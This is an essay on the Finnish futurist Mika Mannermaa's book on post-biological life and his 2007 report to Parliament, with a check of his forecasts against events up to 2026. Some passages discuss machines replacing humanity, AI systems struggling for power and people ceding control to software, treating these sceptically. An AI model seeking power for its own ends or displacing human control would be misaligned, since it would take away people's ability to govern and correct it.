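# Mika Mannermaa's "Jäähyväiset ihmiselle?" (2008): a Finnish futurist on post-biological life

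## The author, the book and its reception in Finland

*Jäähyväiset ihmiselle? Matkalla postbiologiseen elämään* ("Farewell to the human? On the way to post-biological life") is a 2008 book by the Finnish futures researcher Mika Mannermaa (1957–2012). In it, Mannermaa considers whether human enhancement, the merging of people with machines, and artificial intelligence will lead to beings that supersede humanity. Human enhancement means using drugs, genes, implants or other technology to raise human abilities beyond what health requires. Post-biological life means intelligent life that no longer depends on a body produced by biological evolution, such as a mind running on a computer.

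Mannermaa's field, futures research, is the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures, as universities and governments practise it. Its practitioners look for long trends and for "weak signals", small early signs of a change that may or may not grow. They usually build several alternative scenarios rather than try to predict a single future. Briitta Koskiaho (2020), in *Tulevaisuustutkimus vastaamassa perusongelmiin* ("Futures research responding to basic problems"), contrasts this with her own discipline, social policy. Social scientists look at society through a theory, she writes, while futures researchers often start without one. They speak of "drivers" that steer development, but they don't work from a single theoretical structure, because they want to keep the future open and leave room for surprise. This gives them little to go on when they must decide which of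 several trends will matter most, and Koskiaho wonders whether a closer tie to social theory would help.

### Mannermaa's career

The Finnish Society for Futures Studies was founded in 1980, and in 1982 Mannermaa, then in his mid-twenties, was writing for its members' journal. Mannermaa (2007) recalls in *Democracy in the Turmoil of the Future* that he went to Stockholm that year for his first world conference on futures research, whose theme was the future of politics. He reported in the journal that some participants saw a crisis in party politics that societies would survive only through large changes, perhaps brought about by popular movements, while others saw no crisis. He quoted the passage in the 2007 book and found it still topical.

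In the 1990s Mannermaa helped to build the Finland Futures Research Centre at the University of Turku. Its own publication, Futuuri (2017), names him, Professor Pentti Malaska and Anita Rubin as the driving forces of the centre's first years. The early projects were practical planning work for public bodies on changes in working life, scenarios for the city of Turku, environmental decisions in municipalities, and energy and carbon dioxide taxes in Finland and the European Union.

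He also wrote books in Finnish. The title of one, *Heikoista signaaleista vahva tulevaisuus* (roughly "From weak signals, a strong future"), uses vocabulary from futures studies. Tamminen (2004) reviewed it in *Heikot ja vähän vahvemmat signaalit* ("Weak and slightly stronger signals"). In 2008, the year of *Jäähyväiset ihmiselle?*, Mannermaa also published *Jokuveli*. The title is a pun on *isoveli* ("Big Brother") that replaces "big" with *joku* ("someone"), so the brother could be anybody.

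### The commission from Parliament

His best-documented work was for the Committee for the Future, one of the Finnish Parliament's seventeen committees. Kontula and Höyssä (2026), in *Maailmankuvan muutos* ("The change of worldview"), list the committee's tasks as answering the government's report on the future and following sustainable development, futures research, and the effects of technology on society. Parliament set it up temporarily in 1993, after 167 members had signed an initiative asking the government for a report on the future, and it has been permanent since 2000.

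For Parliament's centenary, the committee asked Mannermaa for background material on the future of democracy. The first result was *Democracy and Futures*, a book with an international focus, which the committee launched in summer 2006 to coincide with the Pori Jazz Festival. The second, *Democracy in the Turmoil of the Future*, dealt mainly with Finland. Koskiaho dates it to 2006, but Parliament's English edition gives 2007 for the Finnish original. Mannermaa signed the foreword in October 2006. Six members of parliament sat on the steering group, but Mannermaa took sole responsibility for the contents and called the report a statement on the future as he saw it.

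The committee's chair, Jyrki Katainen, who later became prime minister, wrote in the preface that the next committee would have to take up the report's ideas and concrete proposals. The issues he thought needed political discussion included one from the first book, "every man's weapon of mass destruction", which he expected to create new problems for government within states and above them.

In the report, Mannermaa sets out theses for the years up to 2017 and then for the decades up to 2107. He starts with the broad stages he thinks society is passing through before turning to voting and parties, because he holds that nobody can judge the future of democracy by looking at politics alone. In the introduction, he writes that a *demos*, the "people" in "rule by the people", has so far meant a nation on its territory, but in future may be a "tribe" that shares a lifestyle, a profession or a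 hobby. A tribe may exist wholly or partly online, and one person may belong to many. He treats the clashes between Greenpeace and the French state and between al-Qaeda and the United States as early conflicts between a virtual tribe and a country. He writes that in the very long term most human activity, measured by time and money, may be virtual, and that the jacaranda chairs of the Finnish Parliament may go out of use long before 2107.

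Mannermaa presents nearly all of this only as a possibility. He qualifies much of the introduction with "may" and "it is possible that", which makes it hard to refute and also hard to call a forecast. His firmer statements are often about what he wants. He writes, for example, that it would be extremely worrying if humanity had to wait another hundred years for a working global democracy. He ends the foreword by guessing that a reader fifty years later would find the report too cautious and conservative.

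In a table from the report, Mannermaa compared the habits of futures thinking with those of representative democracy as it works now. Kiiski Kataja (2017) reprints it in *From the trials of democracy towards future participation*, a memorandum for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra. In the table, futures thinkers look decades ahead, treat society as one system and expect change to speed up. Politicians look to the next election or budget, work sector by sector and cling to positions already won. The last row contrasts a future "there to be made" with one "there to be drifted into". For Mannermaa, then, the purpose of futures thinking was to help people choose their future, starting by arguing about what they value, rather than to announce a fate.

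### The title and the question mark

*Jäähyväiset* means "farewell" and *ihmiselle* means "to the human being". Finnish has no articles, and *ihminen* covers both a single person and humankind, so the farewell could be to a species or to an idea of what a person is. It could also be said in grief or in relief. The title reminds Finnish readers of *Jäähyväiset aseille*, the Finnish title of Hemingway's *A Farewell to Arms*, whether or not Mannermaa intended it.

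Only the first half of the title has a question mark. The subtitle, "On the way to post-biological life", reads as a statement that the journey is under way, and the doubt is about whether anything that deserves to be called human will be there at the end. That is a stronger position than the openness that futures researchers profess. The Finnish philosopher Timo Airaksinen had already pointed to a similar difficulty. He argued that optimists are prone to technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society by its own logic, whenever they treat progress in science and technology as leading directly to changes in social conditions. People usually associate this view with pessimists.

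The 2007 report is the closest guide to what Mannermaa thought when he wrote the book, and their themes overlap. Koskiaho notes that the ideologies of the future Mannermaa discussed in the report included transhumanism, the reshaping of people for various purposes, and rights for artificial creations such as intelligent robots. The alteration of human beings is the subject of the book but only one topic among many in the report, which is a study of democracy.

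### The Finnish debate around 2008

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome their biological limits. It had an organised following in Finland from 2003, when the Finnish Transhumanist Association (Suomen Transhumanistiliitto) began as the local branch of the World Transhumanist Association. *Paremman ihmisen puolesta* ("For a better human"), Blomqvist's (2010) master's thesis in sociology at the University of Jyväskylä, describes the association and prints its charter. The association had about 300 members in 2010, when the worldwide body had a little over 6,000. That was a large share for a country of five million, but the association was tiny as a public movement and operated mostly online. Its chair, Marko Naumanen, told Blomqvist that the members included scientists and engineers, as well as many artists and people from countercultures.

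The charter, which the Finns adapted from an international declaration of 1998, has eight points. The association first claims that technology will go on changing humanity, in a direction that may be desirable or undesirable. In the second point, it predicts that material scarcity, ageing and even death might become voluntary, but allows that humanity may destroy itself by using technology unwisely. It then argues that people are more likely to steer new technology in an ethically sound direction if they accept it and help develop it than if they rely on excessive research bans or don't care. The charter offers no evidence for this empirical claim. In the remaining points, the association calls for just and even-handed results, defends the individual's right to alter body and mind responsibly, and extends concern for welfare to all conscious beings, including those based more or less on technology.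 The association backed no party and described transhumanism as an extension of modern humanism.

A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or their technology but differs too much to be called human. According to the Finnish association, a posthuman would have a greatly improved body that neither ages nor falls ill, mental abilities beyond any human's, and the power to choose its own moods and character traits. Such a being could still be made of living cells. Post-biological life, the idea Mannermaa put on his cover, is more radical because it does without the evolved body.

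Airaksinen published *Ihmiskoneen tulevaisuus* ("The future of the human machine") in 2006. In a passage that Blomqvist quotes, he says that future technology is easy to talk and write about because it is interesting and seductive. Whoever commits to it hears promises of global connections from the internet, a better body from cyborgs and good service from robots. Behind these promises he hears the siren call of posthumanism, which he says nobody can resist. He is criticising the appeal of the promises, and a reader can share his suspicion without deciding whether any particular machine will work.

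The subject was also discussed well beyond these circles. In February 2008 the University of Helsinki held lectures on whether technology captures the human. A year earlier, the media researcher Esa Väliverronen had written that, judging by the amount of public talk, anyone who had followed the media over the past ten years had become familiar with gene therapy, cloning and stem cells, but he suspected that a street poll would show otherwise. Since 2000, Francis Fukuyama, Jürgen Habermas and the American journalist Joel Garreau had all published books on remaking human beings. Blomqvist found the international debate split between transhumanists and "bioconservatives", who would forbid enhancement as a threat to human dignity and democracy.

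Finnish had no settled term for "human enhancement". Blomqvist translated it as *ehostaminen*, which also means putting on make-up, but he used *parantelu*, "improving", as well. He noted that most of the technologies were still visionary and theoretical in 2010, so enhancement had become more a cultural and social question than a technical one. Naumanen (2010) raised the same doubt in the subtitle of *Transhumanismi*, an article in the magazine *Spin*, by asking whether transhumanism is science fiction or "science action".

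### Reception

Published responses to *Jäähyväiset ihmiselle?*, and any replies by Mannermaa to critics, are hard to trace. Blomqvist wrote a master's thesis in Finnish on the same subject two years after the book came out. He drew on Airaksinen, an earlier Finnish study of the cyborg and the transhumanists' own articles, but did not list Mannermaa among his sources. One thesis is weak evidence that the book was neglected, especially because Blomqvist chose to analyse what transhumanists wrote about themselves, and Mannermaa was writing as a futures researcher.

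The parliamentary report has received more visible attention since its publication. Kiiski Kataja wrote in 2017 that it "continues to resonate", and used it to argue that Western countries had patched up their democracies without reforming the parties at their core. In 2020, Koskiaho compared the expectations set out in the report with later events. Both were interested in Mannermaa's views on citizens and power, and neither discussed his ideas about altered humans at length.

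Finnish publishers are still interested in the topic itself. Ollila (2023) devotes more than 350 pages to it in *Tulevaisuuden paranneltu ihminen* ("The enhanced human of the future"). The opening chapter covers transhumanism, and a later one discusses what happens to human knowledge when superintelligence arrives. By then, a form of *parantelu*, the plainer of Blomqvist's two words, had appeared in the title of a book from Otava, one of the country's large publishing houses.

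## Machines as successors to humanity

Mannermaa brought up superintelligence in his 2007 report to Parliament, in a survey of ideologies that might one day win followers. Ollila, one of the experts who helped him with the report, has a chapter on the subject in a 2023 book. Mannermaa may have taken the idea further in *Jäähyväiset ihmiselle?* (2008).

Some of the entries are half in jest. Mannermaa includes "Potterism", the belief that life is a fairy tale, and imagines a freedom movement for gorillas with enhanced intelligence. He also expects people to ask what rights intelligent robots should have. He takes "cyberism", his name for the belief that only the virtual is real, more seriously than the name suggests. He argues that people in a virtual world can improve on everything in nature and even adjust its laws, so those who spend nearly all their time there will come to treat it as the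 real world. He adds that they will still have to eat, and that sleep is mandatory "for now". Cyberism falls short of post-biological life because cyberists still depend on their evolved bodies to stay alive.

His argument about machines in government is more radical. He imagines the Finnish Parliament of 2057 with robots in 77 of its 200 seats. The robots have values and feelings of their own, and a robot speaker reproaches members for their language and dress. He then rejects this picture because, he argues, an artificial intelligence that took political decisions would have no use for a mechanical body. He sees political decision-making as purely a flow of information. Wise men once had to travel to court to take part in it, but the telephone, the video conference and the internet have removed the need to meet. In his view, robots and the "even clumsier" biological creatures called people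 would only slow the artificial intelligence down.

This works only if a political decision is just information processing. A parliament also settles whose interests count, and voters can vote its members out. Mannermaa noticed this gap and asks where virtual intelligences would get their ideologies and whom or what they would represent, but he leaves both questions open. Elsewhere in the report he wants experts to keep to their role and citizens to supply the values, which is a good reason not to give power to whoever decides fastest.

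### What he thought certain, likely and possible

Mannermaa's firmest statement about machines is that rival virtual intelligences, together with their developers, are "pretty much certain" to struggle for power over society and the economy within a century. Because the forecast includes developers, a struggle between companies that own powerful software would fulfill it even if no machine had aims of its own.

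He is also confident about more modest developments. He expects genetic enhancement to become routine and politicians to have expert systems, programs that check whether policies are consistent and estimate their long-term effects. Politicians would still make the decisions, and could still make illogical ones, but only knowingly. He proposed that the Government Institute for Economic Research develop such systems.

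Mannermaa treats other changes only as possible. In the very long term, enhancement may alter people so much that societies argue over who is included in democracy and with what rights. Today's information society may also give way to a "biosociety", in which people reshape living things, and then to a "fusion society", in which machines contain living components and living creatures contain implants.

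The report's AI forecasts with specific dates come from the Czech information technology expert Bohumir Stedron. He expected chip implants to connect people directly to the internet between 2010 and 2020. In the following decade, computers would steer scientific research and some robots would receive statutory human rights. By 2040, artificial intelligence would be able to copy any person's intelligence, and the copies would need laws to protect them. Mannermaa presents these forecasts as Stedron's beliefs and doesn't adopt the dates.

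Mannermaa's own "what if" scenarios look 15 to 20 years ahead, and AI is not an independent actor in any of them. He builds them from the relative strength of civil society, the market and the state. In one, global democracy advances and biotechnology develops under rules that citizens have agreed on. In another, global companies dominate, and business interests decide how consumers encounter new technology. In the last, the world splits into cultural blocs. He assumes that some group of people will govern technology and asks which group it will be. His theses for the decades up to 2107 don't include machines ending humanity either. The 2008 book's subtitle, which refers to a road to post-biological life, goes further than both the scenarios and the theses.

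Mannermaa neither celebrates nor dreads the machines. He says he is not a transhumanist, though he takes "a positive view in principle" of using intelligent technology wisely. He finds the transhumanists' ideas about society underdeveloped, even naive. They call for a social order that can carry out responsible decisions, and he points out that democracy doesn't always produce such decisions. But he insists that transhumanists are not oddballs and that their long-term importance deserves attention. He remarks that if robots made the decisions, people could concentrate on other things, such as their lives.

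Mannermaa's real fear is that humanity will destroy its surroundings. He draws on the anthropologist Marvin Harris and on Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, which is about societies that ruined the environment they lived on. He thinks his own culture knows where its dependence on non-renewable resources is leading but is not especially worried. He still writes that humanity should have an excellent chance of surviving far into the future.

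How much people can decide is less clear. In an endnote, Mannermaa cites Karl Marx and the sociologist William Ogburn, who both held that technology and the material side of life change first and that culture and politics follow. He writes that many people might wish it were the other way round. But he adds that consumers influence what companies develop, and that later stages of society will depend partly on the goals and limits people set for human development and partly on coincidence. He therefore leaves room for choice, though much of it comes after engineers have developed the technology. That may be why he wanted Parliament's Committee for the Future to start "futures panels", public debates in which citizens, experts and politicians would discuss, among other things, what should come after the information society.

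### Kurzweil and the sum of accelerating returns

Mannermaa refers readers to two Americans, Gregory Stock and Ray Kurzweil, for the idea that machines will transform human life. He calls Stock a renowned technology visionary. Kurzweil, an inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), appears in an endnote to a table that counts how many generations ago people acquired various abilities. Speech is 100,000 generations old, agriculture 750, writing 500, printing 24, the telephone five, the computer two and the internet one. Mannermaa concludes that the pace will probably increase. Earlier in the report he is more careful, writing that there is "no guarantee" of further acceleration but also no sign of the reverse.

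The table is weak evidence because it lists recent inventions in finer detail than old ones, which by itself makes the gaps between them shrink. It includes GPS and the CD but not the wheel, bronze or the steam engine. Kurzweil tried to answer this objection by combining fifteen lists of milestones from different sources, but all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same point in time.

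The technological singularity is a predicted point after which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee the future. Williams quotes Kurzweil's broader definition in *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, which describes a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil's reasoning starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of technology to build the next one faster, so progress is exponential, and the rate of exponential growth also increases.

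In his first chapter, Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Suppose that in 2000 the world makes one year of progress per calendar year, and count each later decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The twenty-first century then contains

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 10 × 2,046 = 20,460 years of progress at the rate of 2000.

Kurzweil gives a figure on the order of 20,000 years, about a thousand times what the twentieth century achieved. The same method gives the twentieth century 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512), or about 20 years, and 20,460 divided by 20 is a little over 1,000. The total falls from 20,460 to 10,230 years if each decade counts at its opening rate, and to about 14,760 if growth is smooth.

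The assumed doubling matters far more. The figures below all use the first counting rule.

| Assumption about the rate of progress | Years of progress in a century |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 5 years | about 10.5 million |
| Doubles every 10 years | 20,460 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 1,240 |
| Doubles every 10 years, then stays level after 30 years | 700 |
| Never doubles | 100 |

Halving the doubling time multiplies the result by about 500, and doubling that time divides the result by more than 16. If growth levels off after three decades, almost all of the 20,000 years disappear. There is no agreed unit for a "year of progress", so it is hard to establish which row describes the world. The calculation vividly illustrates Kurzweil's assumption but isn't evidence for it, and it has no bearing on whether people or machines will be in charge at the end.

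### Merger, coexistence and replacement

Readers of Kurzweil have described that end differently. Science Musings' *The end is near?* (2005), a review of the book, puts the tipping point at the moment silicon takes over from carbon as the basis of intelligent life on Earth, which sounds like machines replacing humans. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* describes a forecast that artificial intelligence will eventually merge with human intelligence. The book's subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, fits the merger better, because it is humans who transcend.

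In a merger, people and machines become one kind of being. In Stock's version, as Mannermaa summarises it, technology ties people so closely to their machines and to each other that societies grow into a global superorganism, which Stock calls Metaman. In coexistence, people and intelligent machines share a world but remain distinct, as rivals or as fellow citizens. Robot rights belong under coexistence, since a robot needs rights only if someone might violate them. In a replacement, intelligence continues in machines after human beings are gone.

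The best-known case for machines replacing humanity comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) described a coming "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial offspring have displaced it. Mannermaa does not list Moravec in the bibliography of the 2007 report. Mannermaa's 2008 cover uses the same adjective, but it was in general use among writers on the subject by then and doesn't show that Mannermaa accepted Moravec's conclusion.

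Machines could surpass humans in ability without replacing them. Chess programs have surpassed every human player, yet people still play chess. To replace humanity, machines or their owners would have to control the land, energy and industry on which human life depends. They would also need a reason to withhold these from people, or at least no reason to provide them, and people would have to be unable or unwilling to take control back.

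Mannermaa's remark about clumsy biological creatures does not establish any of this. Slowness is a reason to remove people from a procedure, but they still exist afterwards. His forecast of a struggle for power is more relevant, because whoever won it might control what everyone else needs. People could also lose control without a hostile machine. If they hand over one decision after another because software is faster, they may lose the skill and the institutions they would need to reverse course. They would still be alive, but they would depend on how the system or its owners treated them.

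Mannermaa's own account of history suggests that humans and machines could coexist. He holds that each new stage of society keeps the essential activities of the earlier ones but needs far fewer resources for them. Primary production employed 70 percent of the Finnish labour force in 1903 and only 5 percent in 2003, yet Finns had more and better food. By analogy, human thought could survive as a small part of a world in which machines do most of the thinking. The analogy is imperfect because farming survived to feed people, and human thought would survive only if somebody still wanted it.

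Two of the sources Mannermaa mentions are grimmer than he makes them seem. He credits the Czech writer Karel Čapek with the word "robot", from the play *R.U.R.* (1920), but leaves out the plot, in which the robots exterminate humanity and two of them fall in love as a new first couple. In another endnote he reports that the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might escape human control and destroy all life as "grey goo". Those machines would outlive humanity but not succeed it, since they wouldn't think.

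Merger with machines can turn into replacement, even though it looks like the gentlest of the outcomes. Stedron's copied intelligences are one example. If a computer holds a perfect copy of a person's mind, the original person is still alive, and when that person dies, it is debatable whether anyone has survived. Gradual change is harder to judge. A person who acquires one implant at a time may never reach a moment that feels like a farewell, even if the being at the end has nothing biological left. Whether that being is a descendant or a substitute depends on what one thinks makes someone human, not on how fast computers become.

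### An ecological objection and a transhumanist answer

A different objection is that all of this leaves out the rest of nature. Kortekallio made it in *Koneäly ja muodonvaihtaja* ("Machine intelligence and the shapeshifter"), a 2016 essay in the Finnish ecological magazine *Elonkehä*. The essay, published four years after Mannermaa's death, criticizes transhumanism and Kurzweil and is not a review of Mannermaa's book.

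Kortekallio argues that transhumanists start from a narrow picture of the human being as a rational, self-sufficient mind that is separate from the world and treats even its own body as a burden or a tool. They then try to perfect that mind. Kurzweil says that God does not exist yet, but that the universe will wake up once people have saturated its matter and energy with intelligence. Kortekallio replies that, from this cosmic perspective, the variety of species and the habitability of the Earth look trivial, and the planet becomes a springboard into space.

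She also attacks the idea of evolution behind the story. In her account, transhumanists rely on a popular belief that evolution moves steadily towards perfection, and that present-day humans are the last stage before it, whose role is to make the next stage possible and be sacrificed. If evolution has no such endpoint, greater intelligence alone does not make a being humanity's rightful heir, and people have no duty to make way for it.

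Kortekallio accepts some unions of body and machine. She discusses Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist with a device that turns wavelengths of light into sound. He came to hear colours, and then sounds began to suggest colours to him. She thinks his case shows a dependence on technology that everyone shares, including people who wear glasses. She objects to the dream of escaping dependence altogether, which she illustrates with a short story by Paolo Bacigalupi. In the story, altered humans live on sand and oil, while the one unmodified animal, a stray dog, starves among the scrap.

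She criticises Kurzweil most harshly, but her criticism is less fair to the transhumanist movement as a whole. The transhumanists' international declaration, which Mannermaa summarises in the 2007 report, predates her essay but contains part of an answer to it. Its signatories want people to be free to extend their minds and bodies, and they call for open, rational debate about technology. They warn that hostility to technology could lead to unmanageable crises, because development would continue regardless. On this view, an ecologist who avoids the new technologies leaves them to people who care less about living things. Mannermaa's summary does not commit transhumanists to turning the universe into a computer. The Finnish association's charter also extends concern for welfare to all conscious beings, which would include Bacigalupi's dog.

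The reply answers only part of the objection. Species, forests and a habitable climate are not conscious beings, so the charter protects them only as far as some creature's welfare depends on them. The declaration also treats confinement to the Earth as a limit that people may one day remove, which is close to the attitude Kortekallio condemns.

Later critics have repeated both criticisms of Kurzweil. Resilience's *Ray Kurzweil, Evangelist of Techno-Immortality* (2024) again presents his wish to join his mind to machines as close to religion. In *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, a review of his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Sarosiek (2025) finds that the book neglects the ethical, social and existential dilemmas of the changes he welcomes. In 2007, Mannermaa had made much the same complaint about the transhumanists' view of society. He also shared the ecologists'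 fear of collapse, but never took it as a reason to reject the technology.

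## How the predictions compare with events up to 2026

The predictions below all come from the 2007 report, not from *Jäähyväiset ihmiselle?*. The report's main horizon was 2017, so many of them can now be checked. Mannermaa wrote some with "will" and others with "may", and a prediction that something may happen isn't wrong if it doesn't. His scenarios, including one in which the world holds its first significant global referendum in 2019, don't count as predictions because he called them caricatures and said the aim was no longer to predict.

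The first five predictions in the table have a date or a deadline. Mannermaa reported the ones marked with Bohumir Stedron's name without adopting them as his own.

| Prediction | Date | What would fulfil it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland tries online voting at several elections | by 2017 | Binding votes over the internet | Missed |
| Chip implants connect people to the internet (Stedron) | 2010–2020 | Healthy people using such implants | Missed |
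| Computers steer scientific research (Stedron) | 2020–2030 | Machines directing research as well as calculating | Partly fulfilled |
| Some robots receive statutory human rights (Stedron) | 2020–2030 | A law that gives a machine rights of its own | Not fulfilled so far |
| Virtual intelligences and their developers compete for power | within a century | Open rivalry for economic or political control | Fulfilled for the developers |
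| Gene therapy and genetic enhancement become routine | none | Ordinary clinics offering both | Therapy has begun, enhancement has not |
| Mass professions disappear | none | No very large occupations left | Not fulfilled |
| Expert systems check politicians' decisions | after 2017 | Decision-makers relying on them as a matter of course | Informal use only |

### Forecasts with dates

Mannermaa's predictions about voting were unusually specific. He wrote that "by 2017 online voting will also have been tried out at several elections", and elsewhere that voting from home would become routine in Finland after less than ten years of political wrangling. The trial he anticipated took place in October 2008, on machines at polling stations in three municipalities. The system failed to record 232 votes because voters had not completed the last step. The Supreme Administrative Court annulled the results,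 and the three municipalities voted again in 2009. In 2017, his target year, a working group at the Ministry of Justice concluded that the risks of internet voting outweighed the benefits. In April 2025, Finns still chose their local councillors by writing a number on a paper ballot. The technology was not the obstacle, since more than half of voters in Estonia, one of his examples, cast their ballots online in the 2023 parliamentary election.

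His predictions about gadgets were more accurate. He expected that within ten years somebody touring Lapland by motorcycle would carry a whole office, with a computer, internet connection, email, phone, and DVD and MP3 players. Smartphones did all of this within that time, except play DVDs. But he guessed that the Helsinki register office might perform the first fixed-term marriages around 2019, and Finnish law still doesn't recognise them. It is odd that he thought institutions might change so quickly, since he held that politics and culture follow technology after a delay.

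Stedron's implants did not arrive by 2020. In *What is a human?*, an article for Sitra, Dufva (2019) described "implant parties" where people had a small microchip put under the skin to serve as a key or a train ticket. These chips identify their owner to a scanner but don't connect anyone to the internet. Dufva also mentioned Neuralink, an American company that wanted to transfer data quickly between brains and computers. Neuralink put its first implant into a human patient in January 2024, and in September 2025 it said that twelve people with severe paralysis had one. They can move a cursor by thinking, and so use the internet, which is close to what Stedron described. But they are patients recovering a lost ability, so they don't count as enhanced under the definition of enhancement used for Mannermaa's subject.

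Stedron's forecast about research looks much better. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI "seems to have" solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. The Millennium problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems to try, so people still chose the questions and the AI was not quite steering research.

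Programming has gone further in the direction Stedron expected. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). The engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. People are still in charge of the direction, but the model now does much of the work of turning an idea into a working program.

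No legislature has given a robot human rights, and Stedron's deadline is four years away. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a human face, but this was a publicity gesture that created no law under which Sophia could claim anything. Stedron's last forecast, that by 2040 artificial intelligence will be able to copy any person's intelligence, is not due yet. In 2019 Dufva knew of companies that wanted to use people's online data to build digital copies of them, which could keep updating social media after they died. Such programs would imitate a person's posts, which falls far short of copying a mind.

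The remaining prediction is a struggle for power between virtual intelligences and their developers, which Mannermaa thought almost certain within a century. The developers' part in it emerged in less than twenty years. Todd notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, which are direct rivals, together reached annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. The other part would require an AI system to seek power for its own purposes, and company revenue is not evidence of that.

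### Directions without dates

Mannermaa wrote that "gene therapies to treat diseases and human genetic enhancement will become routine", combining two very different things in one prediction. Gene therapy is under way, and two recent treatments are great medical achievements, but neither is routine. In November 2023 the British medicines regulator approved the first treatment based on CRISPR, a method for cutting and changing genes at a chosen place. Doctors use it against two inherited blood disorders. In early 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease using a gene-editing medicine they had designed for him alone.

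Enhancement has hardly started. The nearest case is the Chinese researcher He Jiankui's announcement in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. The girls had no disease to cure, so one can call this an attempt at enhancement. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Dufva cites the historian Yuval Harari's argument that people who begin by correcting defects usually move on to improving abilities. The same may prove true of gene editing, but the law has stopped it from moving from correction to improvement.

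Mannermaa predicted that the mass professions, and the social classes built on them, would be "consigned to history", though he did not predict mass unemployment. He thought small groups of specialists would replace these professions, possibly alongside badly paid "tribes of pariahs" in the service trades. He also expected more wandering experts who sell their skills from job to job, a trend he named the "John Wayne society". The mass professions still exist in Finland, which has tens of thousands of shop assistants and practical nurses.

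Turunen (2026), in *Teollisuuden tulevaisuus täytyy tehdä itse* ("We have to make the future of industry ourselves"), describes Finnish factories in a way that is closer to Mannermaa's picture than to a world without work. Turunen writes that robots and AI are reducing human labour, but that new fields and products are creating other jobs and deep expertise is becoming more valuable. Industry still needs people for hands-on work. Google has promised to invest €13 billion in Finnish data centres in 2027 and 2028, the largest single corporate investment in the country's history. Turunen doubts that this alone will bring rapid economic growth, and thinks Finns will have to reconsider education, the meaning of work and how they pay for the welfare state.

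Todd finds no large effects of AI on employment or economic output so far. At the end of 2025 people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks, still a small share, though most forecasters had expected 4%. Anthropic's programmers are therefore an extreme case. Nobody yet knows whether other occupations will follow them, and Mannermaa's forecast doesn't help answer that, because he based it on the fragmentation of society rather than on what machines could do.

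Mannermaa wanted politicians to have expert systems that would automatically ensure their decisions were consistent and immediately estimate the long-term consequences. Modern chatbots can attempt both on request. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked them for a second opinion, and many Swedes criticised the habit. He was using them privately, whereas Mannermaa had in mind something closer to a public institution that every decision would pass through.

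A month later, Albania went beyond expert advice when Prime Minister Edi Rama gave a software assistant called Diella the title of minister and responsibility for public tenders. Rama is legally responsible for Diella, so this is not yet a case of a machine holding office. But the assistant appears only on a screen, so Mannermaa was right to argue that an artificial intelligence in government would not need a mechanical body.

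### Questions he left open

Mannermaa predicted only that people would raise the question of rights for intelligent robots. They have, and some legislators have answered it in advance. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that bar the recognition of artificial intelligence as a legal person. These laws support his prediction, because legislatures would have had no reason to pass them if nobody had raised the question. They are not evidence about whether any machine has interests that a right could protect.

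Nobody can yet test his related question about the democratic rights of heavily enhanced people, because no such people exist. Dufva imagined a future population of cyborgs, genetically engineered people, digital avatars and "those left behind", and thought the most pressing question was who would own the technology and who could use it. That question arises as soon as a treatment is expensive, even without a new kind of human.

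The table omits lifespan because Mannermaa made no forecast about it. He mentions an indefinitely longer life only in his list of changes transhumanists would like to make to the human body. More people reach old age now than in 2007, but no one is known to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at the age of 122.

### Machines ahead of bodies

Machines have advanced much faster than techniques for altering the body. This fits poorly with the order of stages in Mannermaa's report, where the information society gives way to a "biosociety", in which people reshape living things, including themselves, and then to the fusion society. In a diagram of these stages, Mannermaa gives the information society about fifty years and the biosociety about twenty-five. The time axis marks 2025 and 2050, which suggests that the biosociety should be starting about now.

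Mannermaa named each stage after the main technology of its day. By that test, Finland in 2026 is still an information society, and more so than when he wrote. A defender could reply that 2025 was only a rough date and that AI may speed up biology. Mannermaa also hedged by calling the biosociety "still unformed and hypothetical". The order of his stages may still prove right, but his model has no separate stage for machines that reason, which turned out to be the largest change of the period.

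Software has advanced faster partly because a company can test a new program thousands of times in a day, discard the failures and copy the success to every customer. Doctors have to wait months or years to see what a treatment does, and a failure can harm the patient. Regulators also demand far more proof before anyone changes a body than before anyone releases a chatbot. If post-biological life is coming at all, the evidence of the past twenty years suggests that it will come sooner through computers than through changes to the body.

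### Koskiaho's assessment in 2020

Koskiaho checked the report soon after its main horizon had passed. Her subject was democracy, and her verdict applies to the report, not to the 2008 book. She found that most of the landmarks Mannermaa identified were still in use. Some of his signals had weakened, while others had grown stronger or changed shape. She writes that people could see the problems of 2020 in 2006, but not their relative size.

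She thinks he was too optimistic about democracy and expected the information society to spread faster than it did in many areas. Young people lost interest in elections, as he predicted, but no virtual democracy developed to replace the traditional kind. Virtual methods of disrupting elections developed instead. He expected citizens' participation to become a powerful force within and between countries, but she sees such growth only on social media.

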